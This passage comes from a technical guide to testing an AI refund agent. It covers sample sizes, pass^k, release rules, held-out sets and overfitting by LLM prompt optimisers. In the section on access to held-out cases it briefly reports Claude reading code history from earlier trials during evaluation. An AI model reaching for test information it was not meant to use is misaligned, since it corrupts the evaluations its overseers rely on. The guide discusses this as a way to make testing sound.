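| 30 | 33 points | 17 points |
| 60 | 23 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 10 points |
| 200 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 3 points |

(Miller's own example, with 198 questions, gives 13.2 and 7.5 points. He uses 1/9 for ω², but a correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12.)

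The first rows are rough because the formula relies on the central limit theorem, which is less accurate with few cases. They still show that Anthropic's suggested 20 to 50 cases suit only the large gains of early development. Two versions of the same agent usually resemble each other more than assumed in the table, so the shop can detect smaller differences. Extra trials also help more, because variation between trials makes up a larger share of the total variation.

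The table also applies to the earlier example, in which a new prompt raised the pass rate on the captured failures from 41% to 55%. With ten trials per case, trial noise alone would rarely change the pass rate by more than about 4 points, so the improvement on those 60 cases is real. For similar requests from other customers, the same assumptions give a gain of roughly 6 to 22 points, so the shop can expect an improvement but shouldn't promise 14 points.

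### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe how an agent does over several trials. Anthropic defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k as the chance that all k succeed. For a case with pass rate p, and independent trials,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a case that the agent passes 75% of the time, the two soon diverge.

| Trials (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
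|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 6% |

pass@k suits a tool that can try several answers and keep one that works, such as a coding assistant with reliable tests. The shop should use pass^k, because each customer gets one conversation and a correct refund for the next customer doesn't help her.

The score for a whole set is the average of the measure calculated for each case. For the 60 captured failures, pass^3 is about 24%. Cubing their average pass rate of 41% would give only 7%, because that assumes every case has the same pass rate, when the agent nearly always passes 16 of them.

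### Why "everything must pass" blocks sound releases

Programmers often refuse to release software until every test passes. Suppose an agent passes each of 100 cases 99% of the time. It will pass all 100 in only 37% of runs (0.99^100), so this rule would block it nearly two times out of three. To pass all 100 in 95% of runs, the agent would need to pass each case about 99.95% of the time.

Developers faced with such a rule will probably rerun failures until they pass. If a pass on either of two attempts is enough, a case that the agent handles correctly half the time gets through 75% of the time. The team has then replaced pass^k with pass@k without deciding to. Mullen and Gunderman recommend tracking pass rates over batches of runs instead of blocking a code change because of a single noisy run.

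Reruns are still useful if the shop decides beforehand how many to run and counts every trial, including the first. For a case the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, 20 more trials of both versions will give a much better estimate than one retry. The shop should also look for a cause outside the agent. Anthropic warns that trials aren't independent if they fail because of the same fault in the test environment, such as a lack of memory, so the shop learns little more from ten such failures than from one.

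If the environment is sound, the case should stay in the set. An agent that grants a valid refund only half the time has a fault that customers will notice, and deleting the case would hide it.

### A release rule for the shop agent

Before each release, the shop runs the old and new agents ten times each on all 200 cases. Within each tier, it compares the two agents' scores separately for should-do and should-refuse cases. The limits below are invented.

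| Tier | Largest drop allowed on either side | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 points | Each side stays above 93%, and no case falls from 9 or 10 passes to 5 or fewer |
| Hard | 10 points | The refund expert has read the cases that got worse |
| Adversarial | 10 points | The refund expert has read every new failure |
| All tiers | | No confirmed severe error in any trial |

If each tier has about equal numbers of should-do and should-refuse cases, an unchanged agent would exceed one of the six limits on drops about 5% of the time. Tighter limits would cause more false alarms, and looser ones would miss more real losses. The 93% floor is needed because a series of releases could each lose 2 points without exceeding the 3-point limit.

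The rule would stop the agent that couldn't handle parcel lockers. Comparing the two sides separately would also catch the instruction to refuse when in doubt, which barely changed the balanced average.

The rule doesn't require a statistically significant improvement. If a prompt change costs nothing to run, fixes 14 cases and breaks 5 harmless ones, the shop can reasonably release it at p = 0.06. It should want stronger evidence before switching to a model that costs twice as much. If the shop tried many versions and picked the one with the best score, that score is probably too high.

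Severe errors need a separate pass condition because a good average can hide them. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes release checks for a system that sorts support tickets, in which breaking a policy blocks a release regardless of the overall score. In one test, a deliberately altered prompt raised the share of tickets sent to the right queue from 28% to 35% but lowered policy compliance from 97% to 88%. The prompt failed the check, though it would have passed on sorting accuracy alone.

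The same experiment shows why the list of severe errors should be short. Each run used about 60 tickets, and even the unaltered prompt had a violation in about two of them, so a ban on all violations would have blocked the unaltered prompt too. On another set of tickets, the check rejected a prompt whose compliance had fallen by 2 points, a difference of one or two tickets that could easily be chance.

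For the shop, a severe error is paying the wrong person, revealing another customer's data, or acting on an account without checking identity. One such error in any trial blocks the release once the expert has read the trace and ruled out a grader mistake. This rule will sometimes block an agent that makes a severe error only once in 1,000 trials, but the shop probably doesn't want to release that agent.

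But blocking a new version leaves the old one running, and the shop's current agent is known to skip identity checks. If the new version skips them less often, blocking it leaves customers less safe. The shop should then have staff approve refunds until it has a fix, or change the payment tool so that it won't pay until the identity check succeeds. hamel.dev calls a check like this a guardrail because it acts before the mistake reaches the user, whereas an evaluator usually measures the mistake afterwards.

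### Running part of the set on each change

A full release test takes 4,000 conversations (200 cases, each run ten times on two agents), which is too many for a developer who edits the prompt several times a day. hamel.dev suggests deciding how often to run each check based on its cost, how often it still finds failures, and how much harm those failures would do. A cheap code check can run on every change, even if the agent always passes it. An expensive judge that the agent always passes might run every two weeks, or before each release if it checks for something serious, such as leaked confidential information.

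The shop also has to choose which cases to run. A random fifth of the set has about a 74% chance of including at least one of the six parcel-locker cases (1 − 0.8^6). Picking some cases from every failure type and delivery method would guarantee at least one, which fits Qiu's advice to spread a small subset over as many sources as possible.

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, tested a more elaborate method on agents that fix software bugs. They argue that a failure on one case says too little about a regression, while the overall score says too little about where it is. Their system therefore works with groups of similar cases, which they call slices:

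1. Run the old agent on every case, and group cases that have similar logs and mostly the same result.
2. Run the new agent on one to four cases from each slice.
3. Use changes in its behaviour to predict which slices have got worse.
4. Put those slices first, so that developers investigate them before the rest.

The researchers tried two model changes and two prompt changes on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They measured how early in the list the worsened slices appeared. Compared with a random order, the method improved this measure by 7.7% to 49.5%. Running more cases per slice generally helped.

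One prompt change raised the share of bugs fixed from 38% to 62%, but 12 of the 60 slices got worse. Some of those declines may be noise, since a slice could have as few as five cases and counted as worse after one extra failure.

The reported gains are probably optimistic for a team starting from scratch. Muse and colleagues reported the best-performing variant of their method for each change, and they balanced the data so that half the slices had got worse. They also compared the method only with a random order, so it's unclear whether it beats ranking slices by the new failures in the sample. The savings are also modest, since four cases from each of 52 slices use 208 of the 500 tasks. With one case per slice, the gains were 7.7% to 34%.

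With 200 cases, the shop doesn't need to train a system to choose among them. It can treat each failure type as a slice and, on every change, run a few working-set cases from each slice once, using code graders where possible. If a case fails, the developer should rerun it and read the trace, but the failure shouldn't block the change unless the error is severe. The rest of the working set can run overnight. The developer should still wait for the full release test before concluding that nothing broke, because the quick run tests only some of the cases.

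## Holding back a test set and not tuning to it

Developers have to read failing cases to fix them. But once they have tuned the agent to a case, passing it is weak evidence that the agent will handle the next customer. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) illustrates how misleading the score can become. In the study, a language model rewrote a prompt for deciding whether courtroom statements are hearsay. The original prompt got 44 of 64 test questions right (68.8%). When the model learned only from separate training questions, the new prompt got 47 right (73.4%). When the model received the test questions themselves as feedback, the new prompt got 61 right (95.3%). This was one run on a small test, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 questions, and the 95.3% is little guide to how the prompt would do on a new statement.

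### Dividing the shop's 200 cases

In the invented example, the shop puts 140 cases in the working set and 60 in the held-out set. It holds out 30% of each tier and, within each tier, splits those cases as evenly as it can between the two sides.

| Tier | Working | Held-out | Held-out should-do | Held-out should-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Hard | 49 | 21 | 11 | 10 |
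| Adversarial | 21 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

A purely random draw of 60 could easily have produced anything from 5 to 13 adversarial cases.

The shop should draw related cases as a group, because some cases reveal what is in others. A developer who has read the headphones case has seen almost every word of its twin. Cases from one incident also belong together, such as the orders that got a wrong delivery date from a courier's faulty data feed. If two of them are in the working set and a third is in the held-out set, fixing the first two will probably fix the third, and the held-out score will rise even if the fix helps nobody else. If someone wrote a case by copying the trap in a known failure, it belongs in that failure's group too.

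So the shop draws whole groups:

1. Join twins, copies and cases from the same incident into groups.
2. Sort the groups by the date of the incident.
3. Starting with the latest, put groups into the held-out set until each tier and side is full, skipping any group that no longer fits.
4. Put everything else in the working set.

The held-out set then contains 18 of the 60 twin pairs, 15 of the 50 ordinary sessions that went well, and the 9 adversarial cases.

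Later incidents are better for the held-out set because they are probably more like next month's customer requests, and the shop wants to know how the agent will handle those. Developers have also had less time to hear about these failures and adjust the prompt. But recent cases may be harder or easier than older ones, for instance if they all come from the Christmas rush.

A team with only 20 or 30 cases can't hold many back. It may do better to tune on all of them and use next month's failures as the held-out set, as long as somebody writes up those failures before the developers see them.

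### Matching the split to the claim

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argue that the right held-out set depends on how general an agent is meant to be. An agent built for one narrow job should be tested on new examples of that job, while one meant to handle any web task should be tested on tasks it has never seen. Most of the agent benchmarks they reviewed had no suitable held-out set, and seven had none at all and no stated plan to add one. Without a suitable set, developers can take shortcuts unintentionally.

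| Claim | What to hold out | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| It works for new customers with familiar problems | New incidents | Late returns by customers the developers haven't read about |
| It copes with unfamiliar topics | Every case on some topics | All cases about parcel lockers |
| It can do new tasks | Every case of some tasks | All exchanges, if developers have tuned only on refunds |
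| It will keep working | Everything after a certain date | All incidents since 1 June |

The shop's 60 cases mostly support the claim about new customers. Parcel-locker cases may appear in both sets, so a good held-out score doesn't show that the agent could have handled lockers if no developer had thought about them.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) wanted to make a claim about how their agent performs on unfamiliar topics. The agent answers questions from a fixed collection of articles and cites its sources. Because several questions can come from one article, the researchers grouped questions by article and assigned whole groups to training (24 questions), validation (24) or testing (500). The test questions covered 254 topics, none of which appeared in the other two sets, so an optimiser that wrote training answers into the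 prompt would gain nothing from them on the test.

A held-out test set can overstate how much tuning will help on later cases. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, tuned coding agents on bug reports released up to February 2026 and tested them on reports from March. Tuning with a published method called Meta-Harness raised the share of bugs fixed by 5.2 percentage points. The same tuned agent gained only 1.2 points on reports from July, most of them in programming languages that had not appeared in the tuning tasks. Because the July set changed both the date and the languages, we can't tell how much of the loss was due to time.

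### Why the best of many versions scores too high

A team that never reads the held-out cases can still get a misleading score by testing many versions on them and keeping the best. Suppose the shop's developers try 20 prompts, each of which would pass 70% of all such requests, and the results are independent. On 60 cases with one trial each, the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60), or 5.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will average about 81%, although it is no better than the other 19.

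| Versions tried | Average best score on 60 cases | Average best score on 140 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 77% | 74% |
| 20 | 81% | 77% |
| 100 | 84% | 79% |

The remedy is to choose a version on one set and measure it on another. If the shop picks the winner on the 140 working cases and runs only that version on the held-out set, its average score there is 70%, which is correct.

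Repeated release attempts cause the same problem more slowly. Suppose a faulty version has a 20% chance of passing the release test by luck. If the developers submit it five times, with small changes that don't fix the fault, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). Before a second attempt, the shop should ask for evidence from the working set that something has changed.

Developers can check for overfitting, which means tuning the agent to the particular cases they can see, by comparing how much its scores have risen on the working set and the held-out set. A higher score on the working set isn't enough evidence, since those cases may be easier. Suppose the old agent scored 74% on the working set and 72% on the held-out set, and a month of tuning has raised these to 86% and 75%. The score rose 12 points on the working set but only 3 on the held-out set, which suggests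 overfitting. Developers would be unwise to promise a 12-point gain on new cases, although with only 60 held-out cases, the true gain could be several points above or below 3.

### Repair, gate and scorecard

Some teams now let a language model do the tuning. It reads failed traces, edits the agent's prompt or tools, tests the result, and repeats. Such an optimiser can try far more versions than a person, so the choice among them needs more care. Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, describe how engineers at Airbnb divide their cases into three sets:

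- **Repair:** the optimiser reads these cases, proposes changes and tries them out.
- **Gate:** these cases decide which changes to accept and which version to submit.
- **Scorecard:** nobody uses these cases until the search is over, and then only once, to report the result.

The gate is needed because the optimiser has seen the repair cases, and a version that memorised them would score very well on them. But the chosen version's gate score is also too high, because that version was picked for scoring best on the gate cases, so the final result comes from the scorecard.

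On the retail and telecom customer-service domains of τ²-bench, the engineers used 20 cases for repair, 20 for the gate and 74 for the scorecard. On a test of multi-step tool use from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), they used 100 for repair, 100 for the gate and 600 for the scorecard.

Setting aside 40 of the shop's 140 working cases as a third set, to serve as a gate, would leave 100 for repairs, and a score on 40 cases has a standard error of about 7 points. That isn't worth it for a developer who writes three prompts a week and has reasons for each. If an optimiser is going to produce 50 candidates overnight, the shop probably does need a gate, since otherwise the optimiser will submit whichever version fits the visible cases best.

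In the Airbnb experiments, the engineers' own optimiser gained more when it used the gate in every round, as it normally did, than when it used the gate only at the end. With the gate only at the end, its average gain on the scorecard fell from 14.9 points to 12.9 on the retail tasks and from 14.2 to 10.7 on BFCL. On the telecom tasks it fell from 10.1 to 1.4, but the engineers scored the two versions by slightly different procedures there. They didn't test the optimiser without any gate.

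Trivedy (2026), in *Better Harness*, gives a simpler recipe with two sets, used at LangChain, which sells tools for building agents. It goes roughly like this:

1. Tag each case with the behaviour it tests, such as choosing a tool or asking a follow-up question.
2. Divide the cases within each tag into an optimisation set and a holdout set.
3. Run the unchanged agent on both.
4. Make one targeted change at a time, and check that cases which used to pass still do.
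5. Have a person read the changes.

The baseline on both sets makes it possible to compare gains. The human review catches instructions that fit only the optimisation cases. According to Trivedy, these may do no harm on other cases but still waste tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for. The article lists the instructions that the process produced but gives no held-out scores, so it is better evidence of what LangChain does than of how well the recipe works.

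### Using a held-out set more than once

Ideally, the shop would use its 60 held-out cases only once, but every release needs a test and hard cases take a long time to write. Computer scientists have developed two procedures for reusing held-out data safely.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed one called Thresholdout. A program stands between the developers and the held-out set. In the shop's terms, it does the following for each new version:

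1. Calculate the version's score on the working set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which the program blurs with random noise, report only the working-set score.
3. If they differ by more, report the held-out score with some noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

With a threshold of 5 points, if a version scores 80% on the working set and 78% on the held-out set, the developers would usually see a score of 80%. They would learn almost nothing except that they haven't overfitted. If a version scores 88% and 76%, they would see a score near 76%, and the budget would shrink.

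The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the answers can depend on any one case. Replacing a single held-out case changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^ε, where

ε = 2B / (σn)

Here B is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and n is the number of held-out cases. If ε is small, the developers can't learn enough about individual cases to fit them, and with high probability every answer stays close to the true score. The number of cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but faster with the budget. A team with plenty of data can therefore ask very many questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

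The shop has only 60 cases. Setting σ to 0.05 would typically put an answer off by about 7 points, and with a budget of 5, ε would still be 3.3. Replacing one case could then make some answers 28 times more or less likely, which is hardly any protection.

Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed the other procedure, the Ladder, for public leaderboards in machine learning competitions. The organisers publish a new score only if it beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, and they round it to the nearest step. Otherwise, they publish the old best score again. A competitor who submits hundreds of tiny variations learns nothing from them unless one is clearly better.

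Blum and Hardt proved that the published best score stays close to the true score of the best submission, even when competitors choose each submission after seeing the earlier answers. With k submissions and n cases, the error is at most roughly proportional to

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

For 20 submissions, the theorem limits the error to about 0.07 with 50,000 cases and 0.49 with 60, and the second limit is too loose to be useful. The theorem also covers only the best score on the board, not the accuracy of each submission's score.

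The idea behind the Ladder is still useful for a small set. The shop can give its developers a new held-out score only when a version beats the last release by at least 5 points, and otherwise tell them there was no clear improvement. If 3 of 20 versions get a new score, there are only 1,140 possible combinations of which three they were, so the developers learn little that they could fit a prompt to. Exact scores would reveal more, because each test has 61 possible results.

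### Why public test sets wore out less than feared

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years without any such protection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) looked for harm from this reuse by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two well-known image collections. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet one.

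The details suggest that overfitting didn't cause the lower scores on the new test. The models stayed in almost the same order, and a one-point improvement on the old test came with an improvement of more than a point on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old pictures, the newer models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder.

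One likely reason for the lack of overfitting is that the competing models are similar. The calculation for 20 prompts assumed independent results, but successive versions of one system tend to pass and fail the same cases. If the scores of each pair of versions had a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 on 60 cases would score about 5.5 points too high instead of 11 points.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested another explanation, that good strategies are short. They had an AI agent search for machine learning models that did well on a validation set. They then gave a fresh agent the training data and an extremely short prompt, and checked whether it could match the result. In a second experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each model beat the best so far, which is close to the feedback the Ladder would give. When the researchers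 deliberately made the agent overfit, short prompts no longer reproduced its results. This makes sense because there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so there is less chance that one of them matches the test by luck.

This should reassure the shop only to a limited extent. No one could have written a separate rule for each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's old test, but a prompt can easily hold 60 rules.

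### What happened when language models did the tuning

In several experiments from 2026, the share of an automatic improvement that carried over to held-out tasks ranged from none to most.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the command-line benchmark, into three sets. An optimiser rewrote the agent's harness using 45 tasks. The researchers then chose the best version using 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. They did this with three models.

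| Model | Starting harness | Tuned harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The average gain was zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to severe overfitting, but their other results suggest that tuning gained little even on the tasks it used. When they tuned and tested on all 89 tasks, the share of tasks passed on one attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The gains were larger when the method could make five attempts and keep one that passed, but running the original agent five times did better still. With 34 test tasks and two runs of each, the test could also have missed a real improvement of a few points.

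In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) compared five frontier models as optimisers on four kinds of task. In 115 of the 162 runs that had a validation score, the final version scored lower on the test set than the best validation score the optimiser had seen during its search. If there were no selection effect and the two sets were equally hard, about half the runs (81) would score lower on the test set. Ursekar and colleagues say they can't separate overfitting from a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Most of the optimisers did improve the agent on the held-out tasks, but the validation scores made the improvement look too big.

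In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tuned an agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks and then added 10 new ones. One of the optimisers, GEPA, uses a language model to read traces and rewrite the prompt. It raised the pass rate on the first 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%, but on all 22 tasks the tuned agent passed 54.5%, slightly less than the untuned agent's 56.8%. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, and the new text was organised as lessons from individual tasks.

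This result illustrates overfitting well, but the sample is small. Each agent tried each task twice, so the published percentages work out to 7 passes in 20 trials for GEPA's agent on the 10 new tasks and 10 in 20 for the untuned agent. A difference of three trials could easily be chance. The method that came out best rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. Its makers ran the study, and on the new tasks alone a competitor seems to have done slightly better (14 of 20 against 13).

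The Airbnb engineers had much better results with their optimiser, PRISM, which raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on BFCL, 14.9 on the retail tasks and 10.1 on the telecom tasks. In the two customer-service domains, a task counted only if the agent passed it on all four attempts. Other optimisers were less dependable on the same data, as the retail results show.

| Optimiser | Average gain | Best run | Worst batch of repair cases |
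|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, prompt only | −4.7 | 1.4 | −12.2 |
| Hill climbing, prompt and tool checks | 3.2 | 23.0 | −13.5 |
| MIPROv2, prompt and tool checks | 8.3 | 19.5 | 2.6 |
| PRISM, prompt and tool checks | 14.9 | 21.6 | 5.4 |

Hill climbing, which keeps whatever change improves the score, produced the best single run. But with one batch of repair cases, it left the agent 13.5 points worse on average than before. A team that ran it once and reported the score on its own repair cases could not tell whether the agent had improved or got worse.

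The research agent with separate topics also improved on the 500 held-out questions, where its average reward for correct and well-cited answers rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two more runs of the optimiser, again GEPA, gave larger gains, for an average of 0.107. In the first run, the gain on the 24 validation questions was 0.202, so reporting that figure would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

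Lumer and colleagues found that memorised answers probably didn't cause the gap, even though nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers. On those exact questions, the tuned prompt gained only 0.090, about the same as on unfamiliar topics. The agent already got most of those answers right, and the reward depended mainly on its citations. The gap came more from picking the best of seven prompts on 24 questions with a noisy judge. A reward averaged over so few questions has a standard error of about 0.06.

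### Why some gains carried over and others didn't

These experiments used different models, tasks and optimisers, so no single comparison explains the whole difference. Four factors look important. For three of them, at least one study changed the factor while keeping most other things the same.

**Room for improvement.** Ursekar and colleagues found that optimisers gained more on Terminal-Bench when they started from a worse harness. Starting from one that didn't work at all, they gained on average 31% of the points still available, compared with 13% from a simple working one and 2% from a good one. The Terminal-Bench agents in the study with no average gain already passed 63% of the held-out tasks, whereas Airbnb's starting agent passed only 18% of the retail tasks and 6% of the telecom tasks in all four attempts.

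All of Airbnb's retail tasks use the same policy and the same few tools, so they can share faults, and a check that fixes a badly formed tool call in one conversation can help in many others. Terminal-Bench tasks range from cryptography to protein design, and a lesson from one often doesn't apply to the next. This explanation seems right to me, but none of the studies tested it directly.

Lumer and colleagues normally gave the optimiser feedback on which part of the reward was low, for example that a cited page didn't support the claim. This produced a held-out gain of 0.075 on a set of 120 questions. When they gave it only a single number, the tuned prompts did slightly worse than the original (−0.021). They ran each version only twice, but it makes sense that an optimiser would struggle to find a general rule without details of what went wrong.

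PRISM sorts failures by cause and decides whether each needs a new instruction or a check on a tool call. The checks may only correct a malformed request, return an error, or block a call until a condition is met. On the retail tasks, the average gain fell from 14.9 points to 4.7 when the engineers allowed any kind of code change, and to 5.4 when they stopped matching each failure with the right kind of repair.

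The shop agent is more like Airbnb's retail agent than a Terminal-Bench agent. It has one policy and a handful of tools, and it often fails for reasons that apply to many customers. Telling it to count 30 days from delivery should help customers the developers have never seen, and so should a payment tool that blocks payments until the identity check is done. An instruction that travel doesn't excuse a late return probably won't help many people beyond the headphones customer.

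A crude but useful check is whether someone could explain a change without mentioning the case that led to it. Lumer and colleagues tried something similar by removing the memorised answers from the winning prompt and keeping only the general rules, such as one citation per claim. On 100 held-out questions, this shorter prompt achieved 57% of the full prompt's gain, and the rest could have been chance.

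### Who may see the held-out cases

The release test covers all 200 cases, so someone has to run the held-out ones and read some of the results. The shop can divide the work as follows.

| Who | Working set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, and any AI that edits the agent | Everything | Whether the release passed, and any clear improvement in the score |
| Refund expert | Everything | Cases and failed traces |
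| Person who runs the release test | Everything | Scores by tier and side |

The refund expert must read held-out failures to rule out grader mistakes and confirm severe errors, so she shouldn't edit the prompt or suggest wording for it. In a very small shop, one person may do all three jobs, so no access rule will help. That person should test on fresh failures instead.

Telling an AI not to look at the held-out cases isn't enough. Anthropic found Claude reading the code history from earlier trials, which shows that a model may use whatever it can reach. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the optimiser gets full traces for one set of tasks and only an average score for a second set, and the test tasks aren't on its machine. The shop should likewise keep held-out cases out of the code repository where its coding assistants work.

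There is some choice about how much to reveal. Wang, Ge and colleagues gave their optimiser a summary of its validation results, including the identifiers of tasks it had fixed or broken, but never the tasks themselves. This helps the optimiser detect harmful changes. They acknowledge that validation scores may then be too high, which is acceptable for a gate if there is a separate final test. The shop shouldn't reveal this much about its 60 held-out cases.

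Each use of the held-out set should be logged with the date, the agent version, the dataset version, who asked for the run, what the developers learned, and what the shop decided. This includes runs that crashed halfway, if anyone saw the scores. The log lets a reader distinguish a version that passed on the first attempt from one that passed on the sixth. It also shows when the set has been used so much that it needs new cases.

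### Keeping cases out of training data

A held-out case can also leak into the model, which may then pass by reproducing the answer. For a shop, the most likely source is its own logs, which still contain the real conversation behind every captured failure. If the shop later trains a model on its logs, or lets the agent look up past conversations as examples, it first has to remove the original conversations behind the held-out cases. It should also remove other conversations from the same incidents.

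Test cases can also leak through outsiders. A case posted on a forum or in a public repository may end up in a future model's training data. Some suppliers may also train on the requests they receive unless the customer opts out, so the shop should check its contract before the first test run. It can also put a unique random string, often called a canary, in every case file. Companies that filter their training data can search for the string, and a model that can complete it was almost certainly trained on the files.

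Copying held-out messages into the prompt is easier to detect. Mitra and Mahmud searched 19 prompts for any sequence of eight words that also appeared in the benchmark data. Sixteen had none, and the matches in the other three were only stock phrases. Whoever runs the release test could do the same with the shop's prompt and the held-out messages. The search won't find paraphrases, so someone still has to read the prompt.

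To prove that nobody has changed the held-out set, the shop can seal it. A hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add some random characters to each held-out case, so that nobody can identify a short message by hashing guesses.
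2. Calculate a hash for each case and put the hashes in the log, where everyone can read them.
3. Encrypt the cases and give the key only to the refund expert and the person who runs the release test.
4. Before each test, decrypt the cases, calculate the hashes again, and compare them with the log.

If the hashes match, the developers know that the shop has tested them on the same cases it sealed in June. A hash can't show that the cases were fair, so the twin check and the second expert are still necessary. It also can't show that nobody has read the cases, and the log is the only evidence of that.

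### After someone has read a held-out failure

Sometimes a developer has to see a held-out case. Suppose the new agent pays a refund to a stranger in one of the 60. The release stops, and the shop has to tell the developers what happened.

The expert can first try to keep the case held out. She tells the developers that the agent paid the wrong person and asks them to look for similar failures in the working set and in recent traffic. If they find one, they can fix the fault without seeing the held-out case, which then remains a reasonable test of the repair, though not a perfect one. Because the developers have had a hint, she records it in the log. She shouldn't model a new working case on the held-out one, because that would reveal nearly everything about it.

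If the search finds nothing, the developers read the case, and from then on it belongs to the working set. The agent's score from before anyone read the case remains valid. If a later version passes the case, that doesn't count as held-out evidence, because the developers had seen the answer when they wrote that version. The twin and any other cases from the same incident have to move to the working set too.

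The shop leaves these cases out of held-out results immediately and replaces them in the next version of the dataset. The replacements should come from new incidents and match the old cases in tier and side. Nobody should choose them based on which ones the new agent passes.

Removing only failed cases from the held-out set makes the set easier. Suppose the agent passes 42 of 60 cases, or 70%. If developers then read 6 of the 18 failures and remove those cases, the same agent passes 42 of 54, or 78%. The shop has to rerun the old agent on the remaining cases before comparing scores, as it does when cases move between tiers.

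## Freezing the set, correcting it and retiring cases

Replacing used held-out cases, repairing a grader or moving a case to another tier changes the test. Readers can interpret a score only if they know which test produced it. So the shop freezes its dataset as version 1 and saves every later change for a new version.

### What to freeze

The version record has to cover the customers' messages and everything else that could change a verdict. The invented shop's record might look like this.

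| Item | Entry for version 1 |
|---|---|
| Cases | 200 case files, with a hash for each |
| Environment | The test database, policy text, clock and fixed answers for each case |
| Graders | The revision of the checking code; the judge's dated model name, settings and full prompt |
| Labels | Should-do or should-refuse, tier, failure type and incident |
| Split | 140 working cases and 60 held-out |
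| Trials | Ten per case |
| Baseline | The current agent's scores, by tier and side |
| Changes | None, as this is the first version |

The record leaves out the agent's own prompt, model and tools because the shop is testing them. They belong in the log of each run.

Two tests with the same name can differ in their environment. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group runs only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. In February 2026 it also made a major upgrade to its scaffold, or harness, so scores from before and after the upgrade may differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

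Changing the judge can by itself change the score a lot. Suppose 20% of the agent's explanations are bad. The shop's judge catches 90% of bad explanations and passes 95% of good ones, so it flags 22% of all explanations (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80). A stricter judge that catches 98% of the bad ones but passes only 85% of the good ones would flag about 32%. Switching to it would lower the pass rate from 78% to 68% on the same replies.

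Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* warns of small differences between judges in edge cases, such as how precise a numerical answer has to be. It gives the full name of its judge, o3-mini-2025-01-31. The date matters because a supplier can put a newer model behind an undated name. If the supplier withdraws the judge, the shop has to validate a replacement and use it to regrade the old agent's saved replies.

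### Which corrections to allow

Good reasons to correct a case include an expected outcome that contradicts the policy, a grader that rejects a valid answer or accepts an invalid one, and a broken environment, as in several of the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks. A good reason doesn't depend on which agent passed the case, so a promising new agent's failure doesn't justify changing it.

Anyone, including a developer, may report a fault in a case. The shop's two experts then decide whether to correct the case, using the policy and the case record, without knowing which agents passed. The person who runs the release test makes the change, reruns the reference solutions and the old failed conversation, checks the case's twin, and looks for the same fault in other cases. If someone finds a fault during a release, the shop can leave the case out for both agents and correct it in the next version.

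Fixing faulty cases can favour one system, even when every fix is correct, if people look for faults only among the cases that system failed. Suppose a set has 100 cases, each with two possible answers, refund or refuse, and the answer key is wrong in ten of them. Agents A and B both pass 75 of the other 90. Each also answers five of the ten faulty cases correctly, but not the same five.

| Passes out of 100 | Agent A | Agent B |
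|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 80 | 80 |
| After correcting the faulty cases that A failed | 85 | 75 |
| After correcting all ten | 80 | 80 |

Agent A's developers read its 20 failures, find five where A was right, and correct the answer key for those cases. A gains five passes, and agent B loses five because its wrong answers had matched the wrong key. The developers miss the other five faulty cases because A's wrong answers match the key and pass. A now leads by ten points, although the two agents are equally good.

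Reading every case that either agent failed would have uncovered all ten faults. It would still miss a case where both agents gave the same wrong answer as the key, so the experts should also check some of the cases that both passed.

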